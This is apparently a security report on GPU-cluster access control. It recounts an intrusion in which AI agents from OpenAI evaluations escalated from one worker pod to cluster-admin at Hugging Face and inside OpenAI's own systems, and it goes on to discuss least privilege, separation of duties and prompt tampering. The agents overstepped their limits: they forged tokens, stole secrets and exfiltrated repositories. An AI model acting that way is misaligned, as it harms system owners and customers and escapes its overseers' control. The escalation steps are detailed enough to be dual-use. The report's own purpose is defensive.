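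Tailscale, the VPN's maker, has played down this step, arguing that the attack had in effect succeeded because the intruders already had root on a node and the 136 keys (quoted by skybrian in *Tailscale didn't stop the Hugging Face intrusion*). The intruders did already control much of the first cluster, but OpenAI reports that the VPN key also got them past network restrictions around Hugging Face's private code, and they downloaded four private repositories.

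The other key belonged to the connector, an internal service that gives access to many clusters from one place. Hugging Face had used the same connector credential for several clusters and had mistakenly put the connector's identity in system:masters, a built-in Kubernetes group with unrestricted rights. At 22:43, one request to the connector returned the addresses and certificates of all the clusters it served. Hugging Face reports that within one second the intruders had cluster-admin on two clusters.

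Hugging Face had separated its clusters, but anyone who could read this credential in one cluster could use it to reach every other cluster that accepted it. An administrator who examined each cluster's permissions separately would have seen a powerful connector account several times, and could easily have missed that one stolen key would work for all of them.

The secrets also included a signing key, which a system uses to issue tokens. The intruders could use it to create their own valid tokens, so waiting for stolen tokens to expire would not have shut them out. Another key gave them write access to some of Hugging Face's internal code.

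### Where the two accounts differ

Hugging Face and OpenAI agree on the general course of the attack but differ on several details. The table uses Hugging Face's findings as Delinea, Everywan and trackr.live report them.

| Event | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Early activity on a worker, 11 July | Service account token read at 10:10 UTC | First confirmed command at 16:07 UTC |
| Use of the connector credential | List of clusters obtained at 22:43 UTC | Credential read shortly before midnight and used around midnight |
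| Access through the connector | Cluster-admin on two clusters within one second, and later on most of those with the same binding | "Administrator-equivalent, read-only inventory access" and about 54 listed destinations |
| Nodes affected | Intruders' programs on eleven nodes | Root on at least one production node |
| Use of forged tokens | Reading the intruders' own private datasets | Downloading a 731 MB private file from a user's account |

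The disagreement about the connector matters most for measuring reach. OpenAI's phrase is confusing, because an administrator's rights are not read-only. It probably means that the intruders had full rights but at that point used them only to list what was there. Members of system:masters can change anything in a cluster, so Hugging Face's description is the better guide to what the intruders could have done. OpenAI itself reports that the intruders created pods in two connected clusters early on 12 July. The connector advertised the 54 destinations, but OpenAI does not claim that the intruders entered all of them.

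The two accounts also time the attack from different starting points. OpenAI says the intruders went from running code in a single worker pod to administrative access on multiple clusters in under 13 hours. If that period began with the first confirmed command at 16:07, it could have lasted until about 05:00 the next morning. By Everywan's times, 12 hours and 33 minutes passed between the token and the list of clusters, but that period began six hours earlier. The intruders obtained the list about 18 hours after the worker first disclosed its environment. By any of these measures, the operators had less than a day to stop the spread.

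The difference over forged tokens matters more than the difference of a few hours in the timeline because it concerns a customer's data. OpenAI's account is somewhat more convincing on this point because OpenAI could examine its agents' records and published a month later. The 731 MB file came from CyberGym, a set of hacking challenges, and may belong to one of the five customer datasets that Hugging Face had already listed as accessed.

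SC Media's *Dead drops in public* adds some evidence from outside the two companies. It describes 510 files that security researchers retrieved from two public repositories. The intruders uploaded the files between 17:01 UTC on 11 July and 01:38 on 12 July, which fits the period of fastest escalation in both accounts. But the files cover less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108.

### Inside OpenAI's research systems

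The intrusion into OpenAI's systems happened in separate episodes over more than three weeks. OpenAI says the episodes on 9 and 19 July did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face.

Research jobs at OpenAI got software from an internal package server running Artifactory. Many shared the same low-privilege credential. On 26 June, agents used this credential and a flaw in the server's token renewal to turn a forged administrator token into a valid one. Within 22 minutes they had also created two administrator accounts. They could soon run commands on the server, and kept that ability until OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July.

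The shared credential nominally granted very little access. But many jobs held it, and a flaw that turned it into an administrator's token meant that any of them could gain administrator access to the server. OpenAI removed the credential from new jobs when it rebuilt the server.

On 13 July, about a week after the server was rebuilt, agents exploited a different flaw to run code on it and steal its signing key. They forged an administrator token and, half an hour later, used it to list the server's users, groups and permissions.

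On 19 July, agents running on another model found the stolen key in a part of the server's storage that anyone could read without logging in. Earlier agents had left it there, along with the code for creating tokens. The key still worked after six days. Anyone who could read that storage therefore had administrator access to the package server, even though they would not have appeared on any list of administrators.

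The agents then gained cluster-admin on OpenAI's cloud Kubernetes service. They obtained tokens for three more systems: the secrets manager, which stores passwords and keys; the cloud identity service, which controls access to the cloud account; and the build platform, which tests and packages code. They read 956 secrets, including the package server's master keys and credentials for OpenAI's own security-monitoring tool. They also created load balancers, which direct network traffic and may have exposed a small part of the internal infrastructure to the internet.

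The events of 19 July are hard to put in a single order. OpenAI's narrative describes cluster-admin before the three sets of tokens, but its timetable places the reading of the 956 secrets at 14:43 UTC and root access on a node at 15:59. Several groups of agents were active that day and may have reached the same systems by different routes.

Some of them gained root access through a recently published flaw in Linux. The proper fix requires rebooting each node, as Everywan points out, so operators of a busy GPU cluster have to interrupt running jobs or wait for them to finish.

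OpenAI's responders began stopping the evaluations at 17:37, after a security alert earlier in the day. In the first hours of 20 July they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, shut down six pods and disabled 311 package repositories. Anyone holding the signing key could still create a new administrator token without those accounts. OpenAI also started rebuilding the compromised cluster, its Kubernetes environment, its database and its storage.

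Large stores of credentials made both intrusions much worse. One secret containing 136 keys let the attack on Hugging Face spread to other clusters, and the agents at OpenAI got 956 more secrets from the secrets manager. At Hugging Face, according to Everywan, the intruders needed no new software flaws between taking over the first worker and reading the 136 keys, because the existing permissions allowed every step. At OpenAI, the agents exploited new flaws in the package server and a known one in Linux. Narrower permissions would therefore have done more to stop the intrusion at Hugging Face than the one at OpenAI.

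### Requests that failed

On a different Hugging Face worker, permissions did limit what an agent could reach. The agent obtained temporary credentials for the node and tried to explore the cluster with them. According to OpenAI, it could read the records of that node and its own pod, but Kubernetes refused its requests for wider lists and for secrets. A well-limited node credential should restrict access in this way.

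But other agents used the same kind of credential to obtain the storage driver's tokens, which gave them access to the secrets. A test that only tried to read secrets as the node would have passed, even though the node could reach most of the cluster.

Delinea lists other refusals from Hugging Face's report. The system denied 84 operations against its credential store and cluster keys. The node's cloud role also blocked every attempt to change cloud resources. These refusals show that the policy worked, but they did not prevent any destruction, because the intruders had marked the destructive requests as trial runs, which would have changed nothing even with permission.

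The intruders also failed to reach Hugging Face's main production database, in this case because it accepted connections only over a private link and from approved addresses. Two attempts to connect timed out. This protection did not depend on the intruders' lack of a valid password.

Delinea reports that execution policies blocked an attempt to compromise the build system, but OpenAI reports that the intruders modified a private repository and started an automated build workflow, which ran a small program of theirs. Someone then closed the proposed change without merging it, and no altered software reached users.

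At OpenAI, access denials sometimes only delayed the agents. After the package server was rebuilt in early July, they failed to regain administrator rights on the 9th but succeeded on the 13th. On the 19th, an attempt to attach a copy of a node's disk failed from one pod but succeeded from another shortly afterwards. A single denial gives little protection if the intruder can try again with a different identity.

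Hugging Face concluded that attacks at machine speed make ordinary weaknesses more harmful to defenders (quoted in Willison, 2026). Agents can test many more routes than a person and quickly abandon those that fail. Delinea replies that the decisive permissions would also have let a human through, and its figures support this. Only 271 of the 17,600 actions (1.5%) took place in the phases when the intruders moved through Hugging Face's internal systems. An insider who already knew where the credentials were would probably have needed far fewer attempts.

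### What the intruders could have done, and what they did

Cluster-admin access would have let the intruders change or delete anything on several clusters, but the known damage was much smaller. According to the summary Schneier quotes, the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appear to relate to the hacking tests. They also read operational records of searches on the dataset server. Hugging Face found no effect on other customer-facing models, datasets or packages.

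They also did not alter any release. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company checked its container images and published packages and found them clean. The later review found no writes to the internal database and no sign of bulk copying from it.

The company still lost private information. Besides the four code repositories, the intruders took credentials for databases, its messaging platform and dozens of outside services. They also copied some private data through public repositories, though they encrypted at least one of the archives first.

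The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the agents also used four accounts on four other services, two of them only to read data. Agents had already used two hijacked user accounts to probe Hugging Face as early as 13 May, according to researchers cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. The researchers found no evidence of a breach at that time.

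The limited damage is weak evidence that Hugging Face's permissions were safe. The agents were looking for test answers and did not need to delete clusters or change public models. An intruder who wanted to destroy data could have done so with the same rights, and Kubernetes' permission checks would not have stopped a member of system:masters.

The amount of recovery work depended more on what the intruders could access than on what they took. Hugging Face replaced all the credentials its infrastructure used, even on clusters the intruders never entered, and rebuilt a core cluster from scratch. Delinea argues that long-lived, shared credentials make these measures necessary, because operators cannot prove that a thief did not use them on a given system.

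Hugging Face has also blocked pods from reaching the cloud metadata service, so a worker can no longer get its node's credentials that way. The connector now has a separate credential for each cluster. An attacker who steals one could still do great damage in that cluster but would need another credential to enter a different one.

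## Least privilege: granting only what a task needs

Least privilege means granting an account only the permissions its task needs. The storage driver at Hugging Face had to connect pods to their disks, but its role also let it create pods anywhere in the cluster. The intruders used that extra permission to become root.

Jerome Saltzer stated the principle of least privilege in a 1974 article on Multics, an early operating system for many simultaneous users. His version, as quoted in lecture slides by Seamons (2017), covered every program and every "privileged user". A year later, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) extended it to all users in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Their main reason was to limit the damage from an accident or error. They also pointed out that if fewer programs hold a permission, investigators have fewer programs to check when someone misuses it.

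### Excess permissions

A permission is the right to perform a certain action on certain objects, such as deleting pods in one team's namespace. Least privilege means that an identity holds exactly the permissions its tasks need in a given period. Any permissions it holds beyond those are called the excess. Any it needs but lacks are called the shortfall, which causes legitimate work to fail.

The inventory program in the hypothetical cluster needed to write to only one folder on the head node, but it could administer the whole machine.

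Whether a permission is excess depends on the period over which need is measured. If a repair program installs firmware for two hours a year, it needs permission to do so over the year as a whole, but that permission is excess on almost every day. Time-limited grants can remove the permission between installations.

It makes more sense to rank excess permissions by how much removing each one would shrink the identity's reach than to count them. A hundred unused rights to read temperatures are less dangerous than one unused right to create pods. Reach is wider than what Saltzer and Schroeder called a user's "domain", which covers only the objects the user can access directly.

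Role-based access control, in which an administrator attaches permissions to roles and roles to identities, does not ensure least privilege, though the two are easy to confuse. Roles make permissions easier to manage, but a role can be as broad as its author likes. NVIDIA's example command uses role-based access control to give a new colleague the cluster-admin role, which grants close to the broadest access possible.

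Saltzer and Schroeder treated the military need-to-know rule as an example of least privilege. Need-to-know is narrower because it limits who may read information, but not who may change or stop things. For example, a program that switches servers off and on needs no information about the model they are training, but a thief with the program's credential could halt the training.

Network segmentation controls which machines can exchange traffic, regardless of who is using them. It can stop an attack that needs no credential, such as the one on AMI's BMC firmware, but it can't stop an intruder who is on a permitted machine and has an administrator's stolen certificate. A narrow role would limit what that intruder could do, but would not help against a flaw that lets an attacker skip the login.

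### Cutting roles at each layer

The table lists some tasks on a GPU cluster, a role sufficient for each, and the extra permissions an administrator might be tempted to grant.

| Layer | Task | Enough for the task | Unnecessary extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes | Report the progress of one team's jobs | Read and update those jobs in the team's namespace | Create jobs, read secrets, or act in other namespaces |
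| Slurm | Reserve nodes before a deadline | Operator level | Administrator level |
| BMC | Collect temperatures | Read-only account | Power control |
| BMC | Restart servers that hang | Account with power control | Managing other BMC accounts |
| Checkpoint storage | Save a job's progress | Add files to the job's folder | Delete older checkpoints |

In Kubernetes, whoever writes a role chooses which actions it allows, on which kinds of object, and in which namespace. These choices can be fine-grained. For example, NVIDIA's roles for its AIPerf tool let the pods that run a test "patch" a job's record (change parts of it) but not "update" it (replace the whole record). NVIDIA withholds "update" because it would let a pod rewrite the job's specification.

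That reasoning is only partly convincing. Kubernetes roles can't restrict a patch to particular fields, so a compromised pod could patch the specification too, unless some other check prevents it. A role can grant access to a job's status alone, but AIPerf's pods would need more than that because they also write annotations, which are stored in the job's main record.

Slurm has two levels above ordinary users. An Operator can manage accounts and their limits, see records that the site hides from other users, and reserve nodes. An Administrator can also change anything in the running scheduler, including other people's jobs. Someone who sets up accounts for new teams needs only the Operator level. A thief with an Operator's credential could still reserve every free node and keep new jobs from starting.

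Redfish, the standard interface for modern BMCs, defines read-only, operator and administrator roles. Vendors implement these roles differently, so a site should test whether its operator role can install firmware as well as restart a server. Each BMC also needs its own administrator password, because using a read-only account to monitor temperatures doesn't help much if all 1,000 machines share the same administrator password.

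Programs need separate service accounts for separate functions, and cloud accounts should also be separated by function. Kubernetes' guidelines advise against managing clusters with a root or administrator account, and recommend different credentials for the management cluster and the clusters it creates.

Even a small team can make this kind of split. Atzenhofer-Baumgartner and colleagues run their Austrian cluster with the equivalent of about one and a half full-time staff. Their public website accepts requests to add a member or change a storage quota, but it holds no credentials for the cluster. A separate program on the cluster collects approved requests and carries them out. An intruder who broke into the website could not steal cluster credentials from it, but might be able to forge an approved request.

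### NVIDIA's two clusters

Mission Control, NVIDIA's software for running its large GPU systems, applies least privilege to whole clusters. Its services run on two Kubernetes clusters. Services that need the out-of-band network, which connects to the BMCs, run on one cluster, and the others run on the second.

The user cluster contains the GPU servers and uses Run:ai to allocate GPUs to researchers. The admin cluster has only three machines, which run the monitoring tools and the programs that automatically recover jobs and hardware. A researcher's pod therefore never runs in the same Kubernetes cluster as a program that can switch off servers.

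After installation, the GPU servers can still connect to the admin cluster's API server, because the head nodes forward requests from one of their network ports to it and by default accept connections from any node. NVIDIA's hardening guide includes a one-line rack test that tries this port. All 18 servers connect before the fix, and every attempt times out afterwards.

A connection alone gives no permissions, because the API server requires a credential. But someone who stole an administrator's certificate could have used it from any GPU server. An attacker without a certificate could have tried to exploit a flaw in the API server.

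The fix starts with firewall rules on the head nodes that accept connections to the forwarding port from the head nodes and the admin cluster, and drop all others. The guide then adds rules on the network switches to protect the API server's port, which a GPU server might otherwise contact directly. The rack test checks only the forwarding port, so an administrator who stopped after the firewall rules would see 18 timeouts and might wrongly conclude that the admin cluster was closed off.

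The guide's setup also includes Kyverno, a program that checks each new object before Kubernetes saves it and rejects those that break a policy. One policy forbids privileged pods. Some of the cluster's own system components already break these policies because they need high privileges to work. Under NVIDIA's settings, these components keep running and their violations are logged. New pods and changed versions of existing pods must comply, even in system namespaces.

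This is a sensible way to add rules to a working cluster, since a strict check on everything could stop the network or the storage. The risk is that the exceptions become permanent. An intruder who takes over a tolerated component gains its privileges, and these components are often the most powerful pods on the cluster. Kyverno may also reject a security fix for a tolerated component because the fixed version breaks the same policy, so somebody has to write a specific exception first. That is a good time to check whether the component still needs the privilege.

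A policy like this would have rejected the privileged pod that the intruders created at Hugging Face, but it would not have stopped someone who already had cluster-admin, because that role includes permission to delete the policy.

### NIST's guidance for supercomputers

NIST, the US standards agency, has published two guides on securing supercomputers that also apply to GPU clusters. One of them, *High-Performance Computing Security Architecture, Threat Analysis, and Security Posture* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), divides a system into four zones, for access, computing, storage and management. Ordinary users never need to log in to the management zone, so only administrators can. Even fewer people can often log in to the machines that hold the configuration of all the others.

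According to the guide, root on one compute node may be equivalent to root on every system in the cluster, depending on the configuration, because each machine accepts the user identity that another reports. Guo and colleagues also say that it is not practical to separate administrators' rights over storage from their rights over the computers that use it. A site with four zones on its diagram may therefore have only one in practice, and should test what root on a compute node can do in the other zones.

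The second guide, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*, adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls to supercomputers. Guo, Licata and colleagues published a draft in May 2025. The final version came out on 4 May 2026 and adapts 60 controls (NIST, 2026).

The draft says that access rights in one zone may not automatically carry over to another. Users can log in only to compute nodes the scheduler has assigned to them. Administrators connect to the management zone by a route that does not overlap with the users' route, such as a separate network.

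Administrators with root access should have a second, ordinary account for their own computing jobs. A job runs with the rights of the account that submits it, so if an administrator ran a downloaded program as root, any malicious code in it would also run as root. The draft makes an exception for maintenance, such as updating nodes one after another through the scheduler.

The draft is less helpful for designing roles. It adds no supercomputer-specific guidance to NIST's basic control on least privilege, and leaves the number of administrator roles to local policy. It does recommend a related check, in which sites review at least once a year whether each zone still needs all the functions it offers. Sites should consider doing this every three months in the access and management zones.

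### Working out needs from logs

Administrators rarely know exactly which permissions a program needs, but they can estimate them from records of what the program has done. This is called permission mining. The administrator collects the log of the program's requests over some period and lists each distinct combination of action, kind of object and namespace. This list becomes the new role. The administrator then applies the role, watches for refused requests, and adds any missing permissions that legitimate work requires.

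A log can easily miss a rare task. If a task comes up at random r times a day on average, the probability that a log of T days contains no example is e^(−rT). The table applies this formula to an invented repair program.

| Task | Average frequency | Missing from a 30-day log | Missing from a 90-day log | Missing from a 365-day log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a job | Daily | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
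| Power-cycle a server | Weekly | 1.4% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| Install firmware | Four times a year | 72% | 37% | 1.8% |
| Restore a system image | Once a year | 92% | 78% | 37% |

Suppose the program also holds 16 permissions that it never needs. A role based on 30 days of logs would remove all 16, but would probably also remove the permissions to install firmware and restore images. If nobody corrected the role, it would block legitimate work about 4.5 times over the next year. With a 365-day log, the expected number would fall to about 0.4, but the 16 excess permissions would stay in place 11 months longer.

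The operators can avoid most of this trade-off by adding rare tasks to the role by hand, such as firmware updates, which they know will be needed even if nobody has done one this month.

Logs can also make needs look larger than they are. A program that lists every secret in a namespace to find one password will appear to need all the secrets. If an intruder used the account during the logging period, the new role will also include the permissions the intruder used, unless somebody notices them.

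For software, it is often better to read the code, which should reveal even requests it makes only once a year. NVIDIA based the role of AIPerf's test pods on the requests that the code in them makes. Two automated tests check the role. One compares it with an exact list of permitted actions. The other checks that a second copy of the role, in the installation package, has no permissions that the first one lacks. A developer who widens the role also has to change the tests, so is unlikely to widen it by accident.

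### How much access goes unused

Large surveys of cloud accounts have found that most permissions go unused. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied more than 680,000 identities in 200 organisations and reported in April 2022 that 99% of the identities had permissions they had not used for 60 days. Microsoft reported in 2023 that the cloud identities it had studied used only 1% of their permissions.

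Both companies sell tools for managing permissions. Their figures also count unused permissions, which are not necessarily excess. By the formula above, a task that comes up once a year has an 85% chance of being absent from a 60-day record. Unit 42's 99% includes any identity with even one unused permission, however harmless. Microsoft's figure is stronger evidence of excess, since rare tasks can hardly account for the 99% of permissions that went unused. But neither survey was about GPU clusters, where a few powerful programs do most of the administration.

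The best recent evidence from GPU clusters consists of individual cases. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes tests of 32 clusters from 25 companies that rent out GPUs. The analyst firm SemiAnalysis ran the tests from about April to July 2026 and uses them to rate the companies.

One company gave each customer a dashboard with measurements from their own machines. The dashboard needed only that customer's data, but it used a key that could read the logs and measurements of every customer, including banks and a country's national intelligence agency. The dashboard did not display other customers' data, but the testers used the key to query the database directly and saw which projects other customers were running and how busy their GPUs were.

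On another cluster, a single key belonging to the provider gave root access to every node without a password. Some providers had also left their BMC networks open to customers. Nanos and colleagues do not say what share of the 25 companies had each problem, so these cases show that some commercial providers allow seriously excessive access, but not how common this is. They report that the leading AI labs rent whole machines and generally limit the provider to read-only access.

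### Services that ask for no login

Some management services never check who is making a request. Anyone who can connect to one effectively has every permission it offers, regardless of how roles are defined.

The best-known example is Ray, an open-source framework for running Python programs across many machines. Its job interface is designed to run whatever code a user submits. In 2023, someone reported the interface as a vulnerability because it let a remote attacker run code. According to Vulners' *CVE-2023-48022*, Ray's developer, Anyscale, called the report irrelevant because Ray was not meant for use outside a strictly controlled network.

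Many users did not keep Ray inside a private network. According to PromptRiskDB's *ShadowRay*, researchers at the security company Oligo found that intruders had been exploiting Ray clusters for at least seven months. Anyscale's argument is weak even when users do keep Ray inside a private network. On a shared GPU cluster, that network may carry traffic from hundreds of other people's pods, and an intruder in any of them could submit a job to Ray.

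Ray has since added a login token. Version 2.52.0 left it off by default, a setting that VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* rates at 9.3 out of 10 for severity. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns the token on by default for local clusters. People who start a cluster in other ways have to generate a token themselves.

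The token is a single secret shared across the cluster, so it keeps outsiders out but lets everyone who has it do the same things. AWS's *Ray Dashboard access and remote job submission* warns that anyone with access to Ray's dashboard can submit jobs, stop running processes and change the state of the cluster. Someone who only wants to look at a chart therefore gets far more access than they need. AWS gives each person a link tied to their own identity, which at least separates one user from another. On Kubernetes, Ray can also have the cluster check each caller's role.

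Jobs usually need no administrative rights. Google Cloud recommends creating a separate service account for each Ray cluster's namespace and giving it no role until it needs one. It also suggests keeping the account's token out of the pods, since Ray jobs are not expected to call the Kubernetes API. An intruder in such a pod would not find the kind of token that the July intruders took from their first worker.

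Monitoring services are often open too, perhaps because reading measurements seems harmless. Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline* reports that the security company Lava found more than 2,000 GPU servers exposing DCGM Exporter, an NVIDIA monitoring program, to the internet without a login. The servers belonged to about 300 organisations, and the GPUs were worth around $100 million. Anyone could see what hardware an organisation had and how heavily it was used.

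Some of the servers also had a flaw that let a stranger crash the monitoring program and possibly slow down jobs on the same machine. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity agency's database, traces the flaw to debugging pages that answered requests without a login. Operators rarely, if ever, need those pages. According to Cybernews, the flaw put hundreds of the 2,000 open servers at risk. NVIDIA has released a fix.

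AMD's equivalent program had a worse flaw, published in May 2026, that could let a remote attacker change the configuration of the GPUs, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0481* (2026). Administrators who installed the program to collect measurements probably did not expect it to be able to change anything. It is worth checking what a service can do before deciding who may use it.

### What narrow roles cost

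Critics of least privilege argue that nobody can know in advance what a task will need. This is partly true of research clusters, where people run code that no administrator has seen. NVIDIA's testing tool AIPerf lets its pods mount folders from the server they run on, because GPU tests sometimes need the server's drivers or local disks. AIPerf logs a warning when a user mounts a dangerous folder, such as one with the server's credentials, but does not block the mount. It does refuse settings that would run its test containers as root.

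The argument is much weaker for the management plane. A monitoring agent or repair program does the same few things every day, and its code is available to read. Engineers investigating a new fault have unpredictable needs, but they can ask for extra rights when the fault occurs, and their needs don't justify letting a monitoring agent create pods.

Narrow roles can also stop software from working. AIPerf's operator tries to create a role for each job, and if Kubernetes rejects the request, the job never starts. This can happen because an administrator may reasonably create the roles by hand and remove the operator's permission to do so. In an earlier version, a missing account name could leave the operator running under an account with none of its permissions. The installation appeared to succeed, but every attempt to start a job then failed. NVIDIA now makes the installation itself fail,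 so the problem appears before anyone tries to run a job.

Suppose that refused permissions delay a repair on the invented cluster of 8,000 GPUs by 20 minutes three times a year, and that all the GPUs sit idle each time. That wastes 8,000 GPU-hours, or about 0.01% of the year's total. An intrusion that stopped the cluster for two days would waste 384,000. Narrow roles would therefore save more GPU time than they waste if they reduced the yearly chance of such an intrusion by a little over two percentage points, even without counting the value of a stolen model. If the roles caused a 20-minute stoppage every week, the reduction would have to be about 36 points, which is implausible. The objection is therefore a better argument for testing roles before applying them than for giving everyone cluster-admin.

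Another complaint is that roles multiply. Ten functions for each of 20 teams could mean 200 roles, and no reviewer will read that many with much care. Kubernetes avoids some of this by letting an administrator write ten roles once and attach each one separately in 20 namespaces. There are still 200 attachments, but a program can generate and compare them. Run:ai similarly lets an administrator assign a role for one project, one department or a whole cluster. NVIDIA's *Security Best Practices* recommends auditing these assignments regularly and removing rights that people no longer need, starting with those of administrators. Some sites will find fewer, slightly broader roles safer because somebody will check them.

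The most serious objection is that a narrow role may still lead to full control. AIPerf's operator cannot list the secrets in a namespace, but it can read any secret in the cluster if it knows the secret's name and namespace. Although the operator's code reads only the secrets that a job refers to, a thief with its token could read any secret whose name they knew or guessed, and many programs give their secrets predictable names. Shortening the list of permissions is therefore not enough, and after each change administrators have to recalculate what the identity can reach.

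Some tasks require broad privileges even when an identity is granted only what it needs. An identity that installs the operating system on 1,000 nodes must be able to change all of them, and anyone who steals its credential can do the same. Operators can split the work by rack among ten identities that each install 100 nodes, but this helps only if the ten credentials are not all stored on the same head node.

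## Separation of duties: changes no one can make alone

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive action so that no single identity can complete it. Even when an identity needs power over every node, this division can keep any one person from using that power alone.

David Clark and David Wilson brought separation of duties from bookkeeping into computer security in a 1987 paper, *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. When a company buys something, one employee might authorise the order, another record the delivery and a third authorise the payment, so an employee who invents a supplier can't get any money out without help. Military security rules mostly aimed to keep secrets from leaking, but Clark and Wilson cared more about preventing improper changes. According to Purdue University's lecture slides *Integrity*, they wanted limits even on users with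 permission to make changes.

Their model's two main requirements are that users may change important data only through approved programs, which keep the records consistent, and that nobody may control every step of a transaction. The person who certifies a program as safe may not run it on real data. Saltzer and Schroeder had included a similar principle in their 1975 paper, crediting Roger Needham with observing that a lock with two keys is safer than a lock with one, because no single accident, trick or betrayal is enough to open it.

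Least privilege does not by itself provide separation of duties. Suppose an engineer on a 1,000-node cluster can edit the boot image and do nothing else. She needs that permission every week, so her role has no excess, but she could use it to put a backdoor on every node in one afternoon. Requiring a colleague to approve each change would stop her, or someone who stole her password, from doing this alone, without removing any permission she needs. Separation of duties can also exist without least privilege, as when two engineers must approve each other's image changes but both can read every team's secrets without needing to.

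### An infrastructure change, from proposal to rollout

Suppose the engineer wants to add a new GPU driver to the image. She has no write access to the image itself, so she edits its build instructions in a repository that records every change. Review can begin even earlier. At Google Cloud, work on a change can start only after each expert reviewer has approved the design.

A second engineer reads the change and approves or rejects it. The repository must block authors from approving their own changes. It must also cancel an existing approval if the author edits the change, so that no one can get a harmless version approved and then swap in a harmful one. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a report by Claude developer Anthropic, describes extra reviews for some changes to security code, with particular teams responsible for the most critical parts.

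A build program then makes an image from the approved instructions and starts it on a few test machines. If the image works, a deployment program installs it in stages, for example on 10 nodes, then 100, then the other 890. @Scale (2024), the website of an engineering conference, describes this kind of rollout for network equipment, with a failure threshold for each stage. At a threshold of 5%, one broken node among the first 10 or six among the next 100 would stop the driver update.

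Tests and staged rollouts are good at catching drivers that crash, but a well-made backdoor would pass every health check. The reviewer therefore has the best chance of catching it before it reaches the whole cluster.

In this pipeline, the engineer proposes a change, her colleague approves it, and the deployment program makes it. This works only if the deployment program alone can write to the image store, because engineers who keep their own write access for convenience can skip review.

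Czapiński and Wolafka's *Zero Touch Prod* (2019), a talk by two Google engineers, describes another check: the system that starts jobs first verifies that colleagues have reviewed the program's source code and settings. But the speakers point out that an engineer could still shut a job down or go back to an old version with a known security flaw. On a GPU cluster, last year's BMC firmware would pass any check of its origin but reopen security holes that the vendor has since fixed. Rollbacks therefore need rules too, such as limiting them to a short list of earlier versions that are still safe.

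The pipeline also needs protection from its own administrators. Someone who can briefly switch off the review rule, or edit the deployment program, can make any change alone. Changes to the rules and the deployment program should go through the same review as changes to the image.

### Five ways to change a model

A company that serves an AI model to the public can change the model's behavior in at least five places. The training code affects what the model learns. Checkpoint promotion determines which saved copy of the model users get. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and the safety filter is a separate program that blocks harmful requests or answers. The serving configuration controls which model, prompt and filter handle which traffic.

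The table shows one reasonable division of the work.

| Change | Proposes | Approves | Executes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | Researcher | Another researcher who knows the code | Scheduler, which starts main training runs only from approved code |
| Checkpoint promotion | Training team | Evaluation team, after testing that exact file | Release program, which copies the file to the serving machines |
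| System prompt | Product engineer | Member of the safety or policy team | Deployment program |
| Safety filter | Engineer on the filter team | Second member of that team, with test results | Deployment program |
| Serving configuration | Operations engineer | Colleague, plus the filter team if filtering could change | Deployment program, in stages |

Reviewing every experiment would nearly halt research, since a researcher may change a line of code and rerun it twenty times in a day. Requiring review only for the main training runs and widely shared code is more practical. Experiments then need separate storage, so that an unreviewed job cannot write to the main runs' checkpoints.

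Changes to the material a model trains on also need an approver. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which a model's attempts are scored, for about a month from April 2026. The company flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or scoring that a model could cheat. Every repaired environment needed a new certification before it could be used in another training run.

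The main danger in checkpoint promotion is that the evaluation team may approve one file while the release program copies another, unless a signature or something similar ties the test results to the file. A system prompt is much easier to alter than a checkpoint. Changing it takes no GPU time, and one new sentence can affect every conversation within minutes.

The serving configuration is easy to overlook because it contains neither the model nor the filter. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* also describes a second failure on the same platforms, in which a few contractors used a flaw to get a key to models outside their assigned work. One of Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos Preview, was available that way for about two weeks without biological filters that could block anything. A rule limited to edits to the filter does not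 cover such cases, because traffic can bypass an unchanged filter.

### Grok's prompt and ByteDance's intern

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot. The new prompt instructed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, and Grok began making statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its review process for prompts. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025).

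The company did not name the person responsible or explain how they avoided the review. Two such changes in about three months suggest that the company required review but its systems did not enforce it.

xAI responded by publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code. This lets outsiders notice a strange instruction, but only after it has taken effect, and only if the published text matches the one in use. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) also quotes a promise of new checks on employees' ability to modify the prompt. Those checks matter more, because they could stop a change before users see it.

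ByteDance alleges that a doctoral intern surnamed Tian tampered with the code of a model-training project in June and July 2024, out of dissatisfaction with how the company had allocated resources (TechNode, 2024). It dismissed Tian in August, confirmed the dismissal publicly in October, and then sued for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. A court in Beijing's Haidian district accepted the case, according to Wang and Jin, in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*. No judgment seems to be public, so the details remain ByteDance's allegations.

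ByteDance says the tampering affected one research project and no official projects or other business. It has reason to describe the damage as large to support its claim for compensation, but also to play it down to reassure customers.

Research interns need to edit research code, so a narrower role would not necessarily have prevented this. Code review by a colleague might have, but it is unclear from public accounts how the alleged changes got into the project.

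### An AI agent with an engineer's rights

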